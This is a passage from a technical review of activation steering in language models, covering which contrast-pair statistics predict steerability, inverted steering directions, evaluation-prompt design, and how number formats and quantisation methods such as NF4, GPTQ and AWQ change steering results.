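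Braun infers that the unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, and that rewriting the contrast pairs can't remove it. The experiment supports this for one model and one answer format. The evaluation used the same form of two-option question for every vector, and one of the seven training types also used that form, which may have given that type an advantage. The experiment didn't measure how much the effect would change if the evaluation prompts took seven different forms.

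### Can the activations predict reliability?

If a researcher could tell from the contrast pairs which behaviours would steer reliably, fewer evaluations would be wasted. Braun tested two such predictors. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the differences of the individual pairs. Separation is the distance between the two groups of activations along the steering direction, relative to the spread within each group:

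d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the group means along that direction and s₊² and s₋² the variances. For the film reviews in the first section, the pair differences are (2, 4), (5, 4) and (2, 4), and their cosine similarities to the steering vector (3, 4) average 0.98. Along the steering direction, the positive reviews lie at 6.4, 6.0 and 6.2 and the negative ones at 2.0, −0.2 and 1.8. The means are 5 apart and d′ is about 5.7, so a shift along this direction should carry most negative reviews to where the positive ones are.

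Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of either predictor went with larger effects and fewer reversals. Between 9.5% and 22.5% of samples moved in the opposite direction to the one intended for the six most steerable behaviours, compared with about half for the six least steerable.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing styles, stock characters such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. The model answered in free text, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour. The correlation between separation and the average score was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.32 to +0.24, which rules out a strong positive correlation in their data.

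Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, again found a strong correlation. They tested six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from three families on 38 sets of two-option questions about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their main predictor of steerability was the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two groups. Across combinations of layer and question set, its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.82 in Gemma 3 12B. With all models pooled, the correlation was still 0.74, whether they controlled for layer or question set.

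| | Behaviours and answers | Separation | Outcome | Relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Braun | 36, two options | Gap relative to spread | Change in logit difference, share reversed | Significant |
| Bas and Novak | 50, free text | Gap alone | Trait score after steering | r = −0.045 |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | 38, two options | Squared gap relative to spread | Slope of logit difference | r = 0.69 to 0.82 |

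The studies measured different things, which may be enough to explain the conflict. If the means of two groups of activations differ by 5, the groups are easy to tell apart when the spread within each is 1, but overlap heavily when it is 10. A measure that ignores spread gives the same value in both cases. Bas and Novak also describe their measure inconsistently, in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores between the positive and negative examples.

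Their outcome measure is also a problem because it is the trait score after steering, without the baseline subtracted. If steering raises one trait from 80 to 85 and another from 10 to 50, the first has the higher score even though steering changed the second far more. A predictor of how much steering changes a behaviour could easily fail to predict its final score.

The effect may also depend on which behaviours are tested. In Bas and Novak's tests, steering scored an average of 90.8 on personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 they got by instructing the same model. On public figures, steering scored 51.4 and instruction 89.1. They suggest that imitating Marie Curie takes factual knowledge that a single added vector doesn't supply. A clear separation between the contrast pairs wouldn't provide that knowledge. The steered answers were also often hard to follow, with an average coherence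 of 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 for instructed answers.

The positive results also need some caution. Both teams used persona questions from the same collection as Tan and colleagues, so their results are not fully independent. Both also steered with the plain mean difference, which is shorter when the individual differences point in scattered directions and partly cancel. Braun found that the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and over four times as long for the least steerable. A shorter vector changes the activations less at the same multiplier, so length may explain some of the correlation with effect size. Length is less likely to explain the reversals, because shortening a vector weakens its effect but does not usually reverse it.

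Separation relative to spread is a useful warning sign for two-option questions, but it is still unclear whether it predicts the effect in free text. Settling this would require steering the same behaviours with the same vectors in both formats and scoring each as a change from the baseline.

### Directions that work backwards

A direction can separate examples of a concept very well and still steer the model away from that concept. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, steered individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in each layer, and looked for directions that detect a concept well but suppress it when added. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one direction for wealth-seeking gave a randomly chosen wealth-seeking example a higher value than a randomly chosen opposite example 97% of the time. Adding it made the model choose the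 wealth-seeking option less often, and the effect grew steadily with the steering strength.

They found inverted directions for all five concepts they tried in each of three models, and re-measured them on questions they hadn't used in the search. They deliberately picked three inverted directions for each combination of model and concept, so the total of 45 can't be used to estimate how common inversion is. The result also may not apply to vectors added to the residual stream.

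This reversal differs from the one Tan and colleagues described, in which a vector usually had the right effect on average but the wrong one on a minority of prompts. An inverted direction has the wrong effect on average, and reversing its sign makes it useful. Torop and colleagues developed a method to detect inverted directions before the model generates any text. They steer one head and check whether later heads that detect the concept respond as if it were more or less present. The sign of this response correctly classified 81% of the 90 directions they examined, half of which were inverted. They then used it to correct an established method that steers many heads at once. The correction improved the results in 27 of 30 free-text comparisons, by between 0.9% and 138%.

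A direction that separates the contrast pairs may either increase or decrease the target behaviour when added to the model's activations. To find out which, researchers have to test both adding and subtracting it on evaluation prompts.

### Which prompts a test should include

A test of whether an effect holds more generally should vary at least the following.

| Feature | Example of a change | What a weaker or reversed effect could mean |
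| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | Ask a question directly, then as part of a story | The vector depends on particular phrases |
| Topic | Move from money to health or family | The vector partly encodes the subject of the contrast pairs |
| System prompt | Neutral, encouraging, discouraging | Instructions override the steering |
| Chat template | The model's standard template, then plain text | The effect depends on the markers around the message |
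| Answer order | Swap A and B, or Yes and No | The vector favours a letter, word or position |
| Answer format | Two options, then free text | Steering changes the choice of option but not the writing |
| Language | A careful translation of the same prompts | The vector is tied to words in one language |

Tan and colleagues always used each model's standard chat template (the markers that separate one message from the next), so their results don't cover a change of template. They also cite earlier work in which results from two-option questions and free text generally agreed. But much of the evidence comes from two-option questions, so researchers who want to make claims about free text should still test it directly. The scoring program can fail differently in each format, so they should check it in both before attributing a difference to the model.

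Testing every combination is rarely practical. Three wordings, five topics, three system prompts, two templates, two languages and three answer formats (two-option questions in either order, and free text) make 540 combinations. The researcher can instead assign a combination to each evaluation prompt at random and then compare average effects, for example between the two languages. Changing one feature at a time from a fixed starting point is simpler, but it misses problems that appear only when two features change together.

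The evaluation prompts should include some topics that are missing from the contrast pairs. If both sets cover the same five topics, the evaluation can't show whether the vector works on a sixth, even if no prompt appears in both.

Each version of the prompt also needs its own baseline, because a system prompt that discourages friendliness will lower the unsteered score too. If the effect is 20 points on two-option questions and zero in free text, the researcher should report both figures, since an average of 10 would describe neither.

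## How does quantisation alter the model being steered?

Quantisation replaces each weight with one of a small set of permitted values, so a quantised model is a slightly different network from the original. The rounding can change the steering vector, how later layers respond to it, and the baseline. The size of these changes depends on the number format, which weights the method protects, and whether the software also rounds activations.

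### What each number format can represent

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent, which sets the number's magnitude. Of the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 keeps more digits, while BF16 has fewer digits but covers the same range as the 32-bit format, FP32.

| Format | Largest value | Next value above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
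| FP32 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |

The gaps between neighbouring BF16 values widen as the values grow. Between 256 and 512 the gap is 2, so adding 0.9 to an activation of 300 leaves it at 300. BF16 rounding can therefore remove part of a small steering vector even in an unquantised model, if some activations are large.

Eight bits allow only 256 codes, and four bits only 16. In INT8, the codes are whole numbers, and the software stores a scale that converts them back into weights. FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats, whose values lie closer together near zero.

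### Rounding four weights

Take a row of four weights: 0.12, −0.50, 0.03 and 0.31. If all four inputs are 1, the output is the sum of the weights, −0.040. The simplest quantisation method sets the scale by the largest absolute weight, here 0.50. For 8 bits, the code for a weight w is

q = round(127 × w/0.50)

and the restored weight is q × 0.50/127. The four codes are 30, −127, 8 and 79. They add up to −10, so the output is −10 × 0.50/127 ≈ −0.039.

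A uniform 4-bit grid runs from −7 to 7, so 7 replaces 127 in the calculation. The codes become 2, −7, 0 and 4, which add up to −1, and the output is −0.50/7 ≈ −0.071. The smallest weight has been rounded to zero, and the output is nearly 80% too large in magnitude. This example exaggerates the usual error because it has only four weights and they almost cancel. A row in a real model has hundreds or thousands of weights, and many of their rounding errors offset one another.

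### How NF4 differs

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced NF4 as part of a method for training large models with little memory. Because trained weights roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero, NF4 places its 16 levels where each should receive about the same number of weights. The weights are divided by the largest absolute weight, so the levels run from −1 to 1. Neighbouring levels are 0.08 to 0.09 apart near zero and about 0.3 apart at the ends, compared with 0.14 everywhere on the uniform grid.

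| Original weight | 8-bit | Uniform 4-bit | NF4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0.1181 | 0.1429 | 0.1231 |
| −0.50 | −0.5000 | −0.5000 | −0.5000 |
| 0.03 | 0.0315 | 0 | 0.0398 |
| 0.31 | 0.3110 | 0.2857 | 0.2813 |
| Output: −0.0400 | −0.0394 | −0.0714 | −0.0558 |

NF4 keeps the small weight, but it does slightly worse than the uniform grid on 0.31, which falls in one of the wider gaps.

With one scale for a whole matrix, a single large weight would coarsen the grid for millions of others. QLoRA therefore divides the weights into blocks of 64 and gives each block its own scale. A 32-bit scale adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight. Double quantisation reduces this by storing the scales themselves in 8 bits, in groups of 256 that share a second scale, at a cost of

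8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) ≈ 0.127 bits per weight

The second rounding saves about 3 gigabytes in a model with 65 billion weights. Dettmers and colleagues found that it caused no loss of performance, but two experiments with "4-bit" models may still differ in whether they use it.

NF4 is only a storage format. To use a weight matrix, the software converts it back to 16 bits and multiplies it by 16-bit activations. The weights keep their rounding errors, but a researcher can add a vector to the residual stream as usual.

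### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Activations are harder to round than weights because a few of them are far larger than the rest. If one activation is 60 and most others are near 0.2, an 8-bit scale set by the largest value has steps of 60/127 ≈ 0.47, so the values near 0.2 all round to zero.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that such values occur in a few coordinates, which they called outlier dimensions. At about 6.7 billion parameters, outliers appeared in every layer and at 75% of token positions. Each sequence contained some 150,000 outliers, in only six dimensions. Setting those dimensions to zero raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by 600% to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for the same number of random dimensions.

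LLM.int8() multiplies outlier dimensions, those containing a value above 6.0, in 16 bits and the remaining 99.9% of values in 8 bits. In a 13-billion-parameter model, simple 8-bit rounding with one scale per matrix raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than a model half the size rounded in the same way. With LLM.int8(), perplexity stayed at 12.45.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, described a rarer and more extreme kind of value. In Llama-2-7B, at most four of roughly 40,000 activations in a layer's output were massive. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. The massive activations always occurred in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and neither dimension was among the model's outlier dimensions. Setting the four values to zero cut average accuracy on five tests from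 69% to 37%, but setting them to their usual averages changed almost nothing, so they behave like constants that the model depends on.

Such constants should cancel in a steering vector if both texts in a contrast pair contain them. However, BF16 values near 2,600 are 16 apart, so a single rounding step there is 80 times the size of a typical activation. The constants can also dominate the mean residual-stream length if it includes the first token. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) steered two models of about 2 billion parameters away from toxic text, and computed the vectors without the first position or any others with extreme residual-stream length.

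### How GPTQ and AWQ choose what to preserve

Rounding every weight to its nearest level minimises the error in each weight, but not necessarily the error in the layer's output. GPTQ and AWQ use activations from a set of calibration texts to reduce the output error.

GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) introduced in *GPTQ*, looks for quantised weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is the original weight matrix and X holds the layer's inputs on the calibration texts. The algorithm rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the columns it hasn't yet rounded to compensate. If two inputs usually rise and fall together, and rounding makes one weight 0.02 too large, the algorithm can lower the other. *G2PTQ* (2026) describes GPTQ and its variants as the de facto standard for quantising a model after training.

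AWQ protects the weights that multiply large activations. If the third input in the four-weight example is 10 instead of 1, the exact output is 0.23, but the uniform 4-bit output is still −0.071 because the third weight is rounded to zero. AWQ multiplies a weight with a large input by a factor before rounding and divides the input by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the third weight becomes 0.06, rounds to 0.071 and multiplies an input of 5, which brings the output to 0.286.

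Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, quantised a 6.7-billion-parameter model to 3 bits. Keeping 1% of the weight channels in 16 bits reduced perplexity from 23.5 to 11.4 when they chose the channels by activation size, but only to 22.4 when they chose them by weight size. The unquantised model's perplexity was 10.9. AWQ's rescaling method also reached 11.4, without storing any weights in 16 bits.

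Both methods preserve the model's behaviour on the calibration texts, which are normally run without steering. A steering vector may push the residual stream in directions that those texts rarely produce, where the rounding errors could be larger. Bhandari and Wade tested neither method, so their results don't show whether this happens.

### Weights, activations and caches

W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. Quantising only the weights saves memory, and quantising the activations as well can speed up the arithmetic. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares three versions of a 375-billion-parameter model with the same 4-bit weights but different activation formats. Using 4-bit activations lowered the mean score on three benchmarks by 0.74 points. The developers accepted this loss because Nvidia's Blackwell processors can multiply in 4 bits only when both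 weights and activations are 4-bit.

When activations are quantised and the largest one sets the scale, a steering vector that increases it widens the rounding steps for all the others. The rounding error then depends on the steering strength α as well as on the quantisation format.

Some software also quantises the attention cache, which stores vectors for earlier tokens so that the model needn't recompute them. Steering at an earlier position influences later tokens through these vectors, so rounding them alters that influence.

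The usual labels don't always make clear what has been quantised. Bhandari and Wade describe their INT8 condition as weight-only, but they used software in the style of LLM.int8(). The original method also converts non-outlier activations to 8 bits for each multiplication, although the results return to 16 bits. Their INT8 results may therefore include some activation rounding.

A model described as "4-bit" may keep some of its weights at higher precision, and which ones varies between models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which looks for hidden computation in two very large models, used 4-bit versions of both to fit the available memory. In the Kimi K2 version, only the routed experts (parts of a layer that each process only some tokens) had 4-bit weights, while the attention weights stayed at 16 bits. In the DeepSeek-V3 version, one attention projection stayed at 16 bits.

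### Three routes into a steering experiment

Let h be the residual stream before steering and F everything that happens afterwards, including the scoring. The effect of steering at reference precision is

F(h + αv) − F(h)

and in the quantised model it is

F_q(h_q + αv_q) − F_q(h_q)

Rounding enters through the vector v_q, the later layers F_q and the baseline F_q(h_q).

The vector changes because the quantised model produces different activations on the contrast pairs. An error that shifts both halves of a pair equally cancels in the subtraction, so only the difference between their errors affects the vector. In the film-review example from the first section, the two means were (5, 4) and (2, 0), which gave the vector (3, 4). If rounding moves the means to (5.3, 3.8) and (2.1, 0.1), the vector becomes (3.2, 3.7). Its cosine similarity to the original is 0.998, and its length falls from 5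 to 4.9.

Even if the vector stays the same, the quantised layers after the intervention may respond to it differently. A researcher can isolate this effect by computing the vector at reference precision and applying it to both the reference and quantised models. Applying the vectors computed from each model to just one of the models shows how much the change in the vector matters. Bhandari and Wade instead computed a new vector at each precision, which matches how people would normally steer a quantised model but combines the two effects.

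The baseline shifts because the earlier layers also have rounded weights, and this shift can affect the behaviour under study. In Makarov's experiments, NF4 alone made the unsteered Granite model more toxic. Baseline shifts can also cause floor effects like the one suspected in Mistral.

### Why the same α can be a different dose

Suppose the four weights in the rounding example multiply four coordinates of the residual stream, and the steering vector has a 1 in each. Steering with strength α changes the output by −0.040α with the original weights and by −0.071α with the weights rounded to the uniform 4-bit grid. The same α therefore has nearly 1.8 times the effect after quantisation, and a researcher would have to reduce it to 56% of its original value to produce the same change. The difference should be much smaller in real layers, but there is no reason to expect the ratio of the two effects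 to be exactly 1.

Quantisation can also change the length of the residual stream. Later layers rescale the stream before using it, so if it has become longer, an added vector of fixed length has less influence. Scaling every steering vector to length 1 doesn't correct for this.

At a fixed steering strength α, a smaller effect in the quantised model could mean that the direction has less control over the behaviour or that the strength was too low. A matched-effect comparison can distinguish these explanations. The researcher measures the behaviour at several strengths in each model, finds the strengths that change it equally, and compares the side effects there. If no strength in the quantised model produces the same change, low strength doesn't explain the smaller effect. In Bhandari and Wade's sentiment tests, the quantised models needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the reference strength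 for a matched effect.

### Greedy outputs vary even at 16 bits

Even under greedy decoding, where a model always picks the most probable next token, its reply to the same prompt can depend on the hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order can differ between hardware. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1.

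Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch size (the number of prompts processed together). Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations, combining two processor types, two processor counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across these configurations, in percentage points, for two of the models on two sets of mathematics problems.

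| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 figure comes from a test with 30 questions, so each question counts for 3.3 points. It also comes from a model that writes long chains of reasoning, in which one early change can alter everything that follows. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about a point.

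Switching between 16-bit formats alters many more replies. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on identical hardware. Most of the tests used six models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the test, 49% to 100% of the greedy replies differed. The replies usually diverged where the two most likely tokens were nearly tied. In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 replies diverged, and in 30 of those the two most likely tokens had exactly the same logit in BF16.

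When quantisation changes the text a model writes, the score often stays the same. Only 26% of the programs Qwen2.5-3B wrote were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% had the same test outcome. On school mathematics problems, however, 19% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

A changed reply is therefore weak evidence that an intervention does anything specific, since any tiny disturbance can change the outcome of a near-tie. Numerical flips also make real effects harder to detect. By the planning formula given earlier, if they raise the share of prompts with flipped scores from 10% to 20%, the number of prompts needed to detect a 5-point effect doubles from about 310 to about 620.

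Researchers can remove some of this variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identified dependence on the batch as a main cause of varying outputs, and describes code that gives identical outputs whatever the batch. In tests by Du and colleagues, standard reproducibility settings made repeated runs identical within each 16-bit format, but outputs still differed between the two formats. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for single greedy runs, and provide software that stores the weights in 16 bits but computes in 32 bits. When 32-bit arithmetic is too slow, researchers should at least use the same hardware and batch size for steered and unsteered runs, and repeat the baseline at another batch size to measure the variation.

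### Models that developers publish at low precision

Some recent open-weight models are already at low precision when their developers release them. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) and *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describe three such releases.

| Model | Released format | Higher-precision parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Expert weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format with shared scales | Attention, router, embeddings and output head |
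| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | Routed experts in INT4 | The same four parts, the shared experts and the dense layers, all in BF16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | Routed experts in FP4 | Most other parameters, in FP8 |

The developers may have unpublished higher-precision versions. Outside researchers can convert the released weights to BF16, which makes them easier to work with but can't restore precision that the release lacks. A BF16 copy on a download site may be such a conversion, in which case researchers would learn little about the effect of quantisation by comparing it with the 4-bit release.

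Moonshot AI also trained Kimi K2 Thinking with the rounding applied, so the model's other weights could adapt to it. The 4-bit weights are the intended model, so an intervention on them tests that model directly. The released mixture of formats is therefore the reference precision, and researchers have no published 16-bit original to compare it with.

To study quantisation itself, researchers can choose a model whose developer released it in more than one format. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, for example, is available in BF16 (56.9 gibibytes) and FP8 (29.0 gibibytes). The weights of either version fit on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

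## Do steering effects measured at low precision match those at higher precision?

In the few direct comparisons so far, steering changed behaviour about as much after quantisation to 8 or 4 bits as before it. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 preprints, on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. But quantisation sometimes changed the unsteered model considerably, which complicates the comparison.

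### Matching the effect before comparing the damage

Bhandari and Wade ran the broadest comparison, steering instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B at FP16, INT8 and NF4. They added the vector at one layer near the middle of each model. Gemma needed much larger steering strengths than the others, so they left it out of the sentiment experiment and used it only in a second experiment, on reasoning length. They ran each combination of model, precision and target five times, with new contrast pairs, evaluation prompts and mathematics problems each time, so the spread between runs includes variation in the quality of the vector.

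Their main question was whether steering does more harm to a quantised model's other abilities than to the original's. A classifier scored the sentiment of the replies, and accuracy on about 200 GSM8K problems measured the harm. They compared the models at matched effect instead of at the same steering strength. They first steered the FP16 model at a range of strengths and set a target, usually half of the strongest sentiment it reached. At each precision they then found the strength α* that reached the target, and calculated

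cost = accuracy at α = 0 − accuracy at α*

The contrast is the penalty in the quantised model minus that at FP16. In a hypothetical example, the target is 50% positive replies.

| | FP16 | NF4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength that makes 50% of replies positive | 4 | 5 |
| Accuracy without steering | 86% | 84% |
| Accuracy at that strength | 83% | 80% |
| Cost | 3 points | 4 points |

Here steering lowers the quantised model's score by one point more than the unquantised model's. Suppose that at strength 4 the NF4 model gives only 42% positive replies and scores 82%. A comparison at equal strength would then show a drop of 2 points for the NF4 model, and steering would seem less harmful after quantisation only because it had less effect on the replies.

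The method makes the effects equal, so comparing them can't show whether quantisation weakens steering. The strengths needed to reach the target are more informative. The quantised models needed 0.74 to 1.12 times the FP16 strength, so they did not consistently need more or less. In a pilot at another layer they had needed 1.1 to 1.2 times as much, but this did not recur in the main experiment.

### The cost of steering sentiment

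Before collecting data, Bhandari and Wade fixed a margin of 0.03 in accuracy and three labels. A contrast is Equivalent if its 90% interval lies between −0.03 and +0.03, Meaningfully Worse if the interval lies entirely above +0.03, and Inconclusive otherwise. Negative values mean that steering lowered accuracy less in the quantised model than in the higher-precision one.

| Model | INT8 contrast (90% interval) | NF4 contrast (90% interval) |
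| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.011 (−0.039 to +0.016) | +0.014 (−0.016 to +0.043) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.012 (−0.039 to +0.063) | +0.012 (−0.055 to +0.079) |
| Mistral-7B | −0.024 (−0.070 to +0.022) | −0.080 (−0.135 to −0.024) |
| All three pooled | −0.010 (−0.026 to +0.007) | −0.017 (−0.067 to +0.033) |

The result for each model on its own is Inconclusive. The pooled INT8 result is Equivalent, and the pooled NF4 result is Inconclusive. Bhandari and Wade call both pooled results descriptive because their preregistered test pools twelve combinations (four models and three behaviours), and they were still collecting data on sycophancy and truthfulness. They had planned to pool because a power analysis showed that a test on a single model had almost no chance of establishing equivalence.

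The INT8 label also depends on how the paper pooled the models. Combining the three single-model intervals with a multiplier of 1.645 reproduces the pooled interval, but that multiplier makes no allowance for having only three models. For the five runs within each model, the paper used a more cautious small-sample method. Applied to three models, that method has a multiplier of 2.92 and gives an interval from about −0.039 to +0.020, which would be Inconclusive. The interval would cross the margin only on the side where steering harms the quantised model less, so there would still be no sign of extra harm.

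The margin is wide compared with the drops in accuracy that steering caused. At FP16, steering lowered each model's accuracy by between 0.02 and 0.05, so in some models the drop could double and remain within the margin.

The choice of target could have favoured FP16. Bhandari and Wade tried a weaker target if the FP16 model lost 0.10 or more at the first one, but they did not check the quantised models this way. Most runs passed at the first target, so any bias is probably small.

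### Mistral's lower baseline

Mistral under NF4 is the only case in the table whose interval excludes zero. With only Qwen and Llama, the pooled NF4 estimate would be about +0.014 instead of −0.017. The three NF4 estimates also varied more than chance would explain, with an I² of 81%, which is above the 50% limit the registered plan set for a confirmatory pooled result.

Mistral's baseline is the most likely source of trouble. In the length experiment, its unsteered accuracy fell from 0.545 to 0.480 under INT8 and to 0.365 under NF4, the drop mentioned in the first section. The sentiment experiment used separate samples and showed much the same pattern, with 0.544 at FP16, 0.498 under INT8 and 0.351 under NF4. Quantisation to NF4 therefore reduced this model's accuracy several times as much as steering did.

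A low baseline can distort a contrast even when the researcher uses the correct baseline at each precision. If steering removes about 9% of a model's accuracy at both precisions, accuracy falls by 0.05 from a baseline of 0.544 but by only 0.032 from a baseline of 0.351. The contrast is then −0.018, even though the proportional loss is the same.

This accounts for less than a quarter of the measured −0.080. The measured contrast is larger than the whole accuracy loss at FP16, which implies that steering raised the NF4 model's accuracy by roughly 3 to 6 points. A floor effect could shrink a loss to zero but couldn't produce a gain. Chance may explain the rest, because the interval extends to −0.024, close to the value expected from a proportional loss. Steering may also have repaired some of the damage from quantisation. The contrast alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

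### Steering the length of reasoning

Bhandari and Wade also steered reasoning length, using vectors built from wordy and terse answers to the same prompts, and counted the tokens in the steered replies. Steering towards longer reasoning gradually lengthened the replies until the models began to reach the token limit or repeat themselves. Steering towards shorter reasoning removed at most 12% to 30% of the tokens, depending on the model, before the replies abruptly became empty.

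The curves had much the same shape at all three precisions and broke down at similar steering strengths. But each point came from only about ten prompts, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

Bhandari and Wade don't claim to compare accuracy losses reliably for this target, because the empty replies disrupted how their method chose its targets. After they corrected for this, one result still stood out. Steering the length of Llama's replies lowered accuracy by 0.021 at FP16 and by 0.231 at INT8. The INT8 losses had a standard deviation of 0.327 between runs, and with at most five runs the standard error is about 0.15 or more, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the reassuring average for sentiment may not apply to every behaviour.

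### How far quantisation turns the vector

In all these experiments, a separate steering vector was computed for each model at each precision, from the same contrast pairs. Cosine similarity to the FP16 vector ranged from 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 and from 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4. Under NF4, Llama's vectors changed most and Gemma's least.

A cosine of 0.945 sounds close to 1, but it corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees. A vector of length 1 at that angle has a component of 0.945 along the original direction and

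√(1 − 0.945²) ≈ 0.33

at right angles to it, so a third of its length points away from the original direction. At 0.990 the angle is 8 degrees and the sideways part is 0.14.

If the perpendicular component doesn't affect later layers, steering is about 5% weaker, and the researcher can compensate by raising the strength by 6%. If it affects some other behaviour, raising the strength will increase that effect too. Bhandari and Wade scaled all vectors to length 1 before storing them, so the cosines don't show whether quantisation also changed the vectors' length.

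Sampling variation in the contrast pairs can change a steering vector's direction as much as lower precision does. In Braun's thesis, a vector computed from 100 contrast pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.9 to one computed from 500. However, the thesis used a different model and different behaviours, and a proper comparison would measure the effects of sampling and precision in the same model.

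### Transferring a vector or computing it again

Makarov's toxicity experiments on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B provide such a basis for comparison. Makarov derived the steering from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic online comments, then had the models continue 3,000 fairly toxic prompts. The main score was the mean toxicity probability assigned by the classifier toxic-bert, and three other classifiers were used to check the full-precision results.

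Besides an ordinary steering vector, Makarov tested clustered maps. These sort the activations from the comments into groups and give each token its own mixture of steering vectors, weighted towards the nearest groups. With one group, the map is an ordinary steering vector. The best-performing map had 32 groups.

When Makarov recomputed the steering vector on the NF4 model, it differed from the original by 11% to 13% of the vector's length. Under INT8, the difference was 2% to 3%. The average vector added by the clustered maps changed by similar amounts in most cases, and by up to 16% in maps like the best-performing one.

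To judge the size of this shift, Makarov also refitted the maps at full precision on random subsets containing 80% of the data. The NF4 shift was two to four times as large as the shift from this resampling. But the subsets overlap heavily with the full data, so they understate how much a fresh sample would change the vector. For a mean of N points with variance v, the squared difference between a subset's mean and the full mean averages

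(1/0.8 − 1) × v/N = 0.25v/N

and between the means of two independent samples it averages 2v/N, which is eight times as large. A fresh sample would therefore move the vector √8 ≈ 2.8 times as far as a subset does. By this measure, the NF4 shift was between 0.7 and 1.5 times the shift expected from new data.

Quantisation to NF4 changed the vector about as much as replacing all 4,000 comments with new ones would have. Most steering studies use far fewer texts. With 100 texts of each kind instead of 2,000, the shift from sampling would be about √20 ≈ 4.5 times as large, well above the shift from quantisation.

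The cosine similarity between the NF4 and full-precision vectors was 0.993 to 0.996, higher than in most of the NF4 comparisons by Bhandari and Wade. This may be because rounding errors partly cancel in an average over thousands of texts.

The changes in the vector had little effect on behaviour. At a steering strength of 3, the best clustered map removed about 91% of the toxicity in both models at full precision, and 88% to 92% under INT8 and NF4. Each reduction is measured against the unsteered model at the same precision. Under quantisation, the map still left less toxicity than the ordinary steering vector, by the margins shown in the table.

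| Precision and source of the map | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 39% less | 61% less |
| INT8, map from full precision | 29% less | 60% less |
| NF4, map from full precision | 46% less | 56% less |
| NF4, map computed on the NF4 model | 36% less | 57% less |

Gemma's figures vary more than Granite's, but they don't fall steadily as the number of bits decreases, as they would if rounding gradually weakened the advantage.

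Makarov also steered the NF4 model with maps taken from full precision and with maps computed on the NF4 model, a comparison Bhandari and Wade had left for later. Both sets of maps act on the same quantised model, so any difference must come from the maps. For the ordinary vector and two clustered maps, none of 18 comparisons showed a significant difference in toxicity. A third clustered map did better in four of six comparisons when taken from full precision, but it was unstable and changed considerably even when refitted at full precision.

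Within the 95% intervals, transfer could add at most 14% to the toxicity that remains with the ordinary vector. At strength 3, mean toxicity with that vector is 0.025 in Gemma and 0.050 in Granite, compared with 0.167 and 0.213 without steering, so transfer would add at most 0.007. Makarov describes this as absence of evidence, not as an equivalence test.

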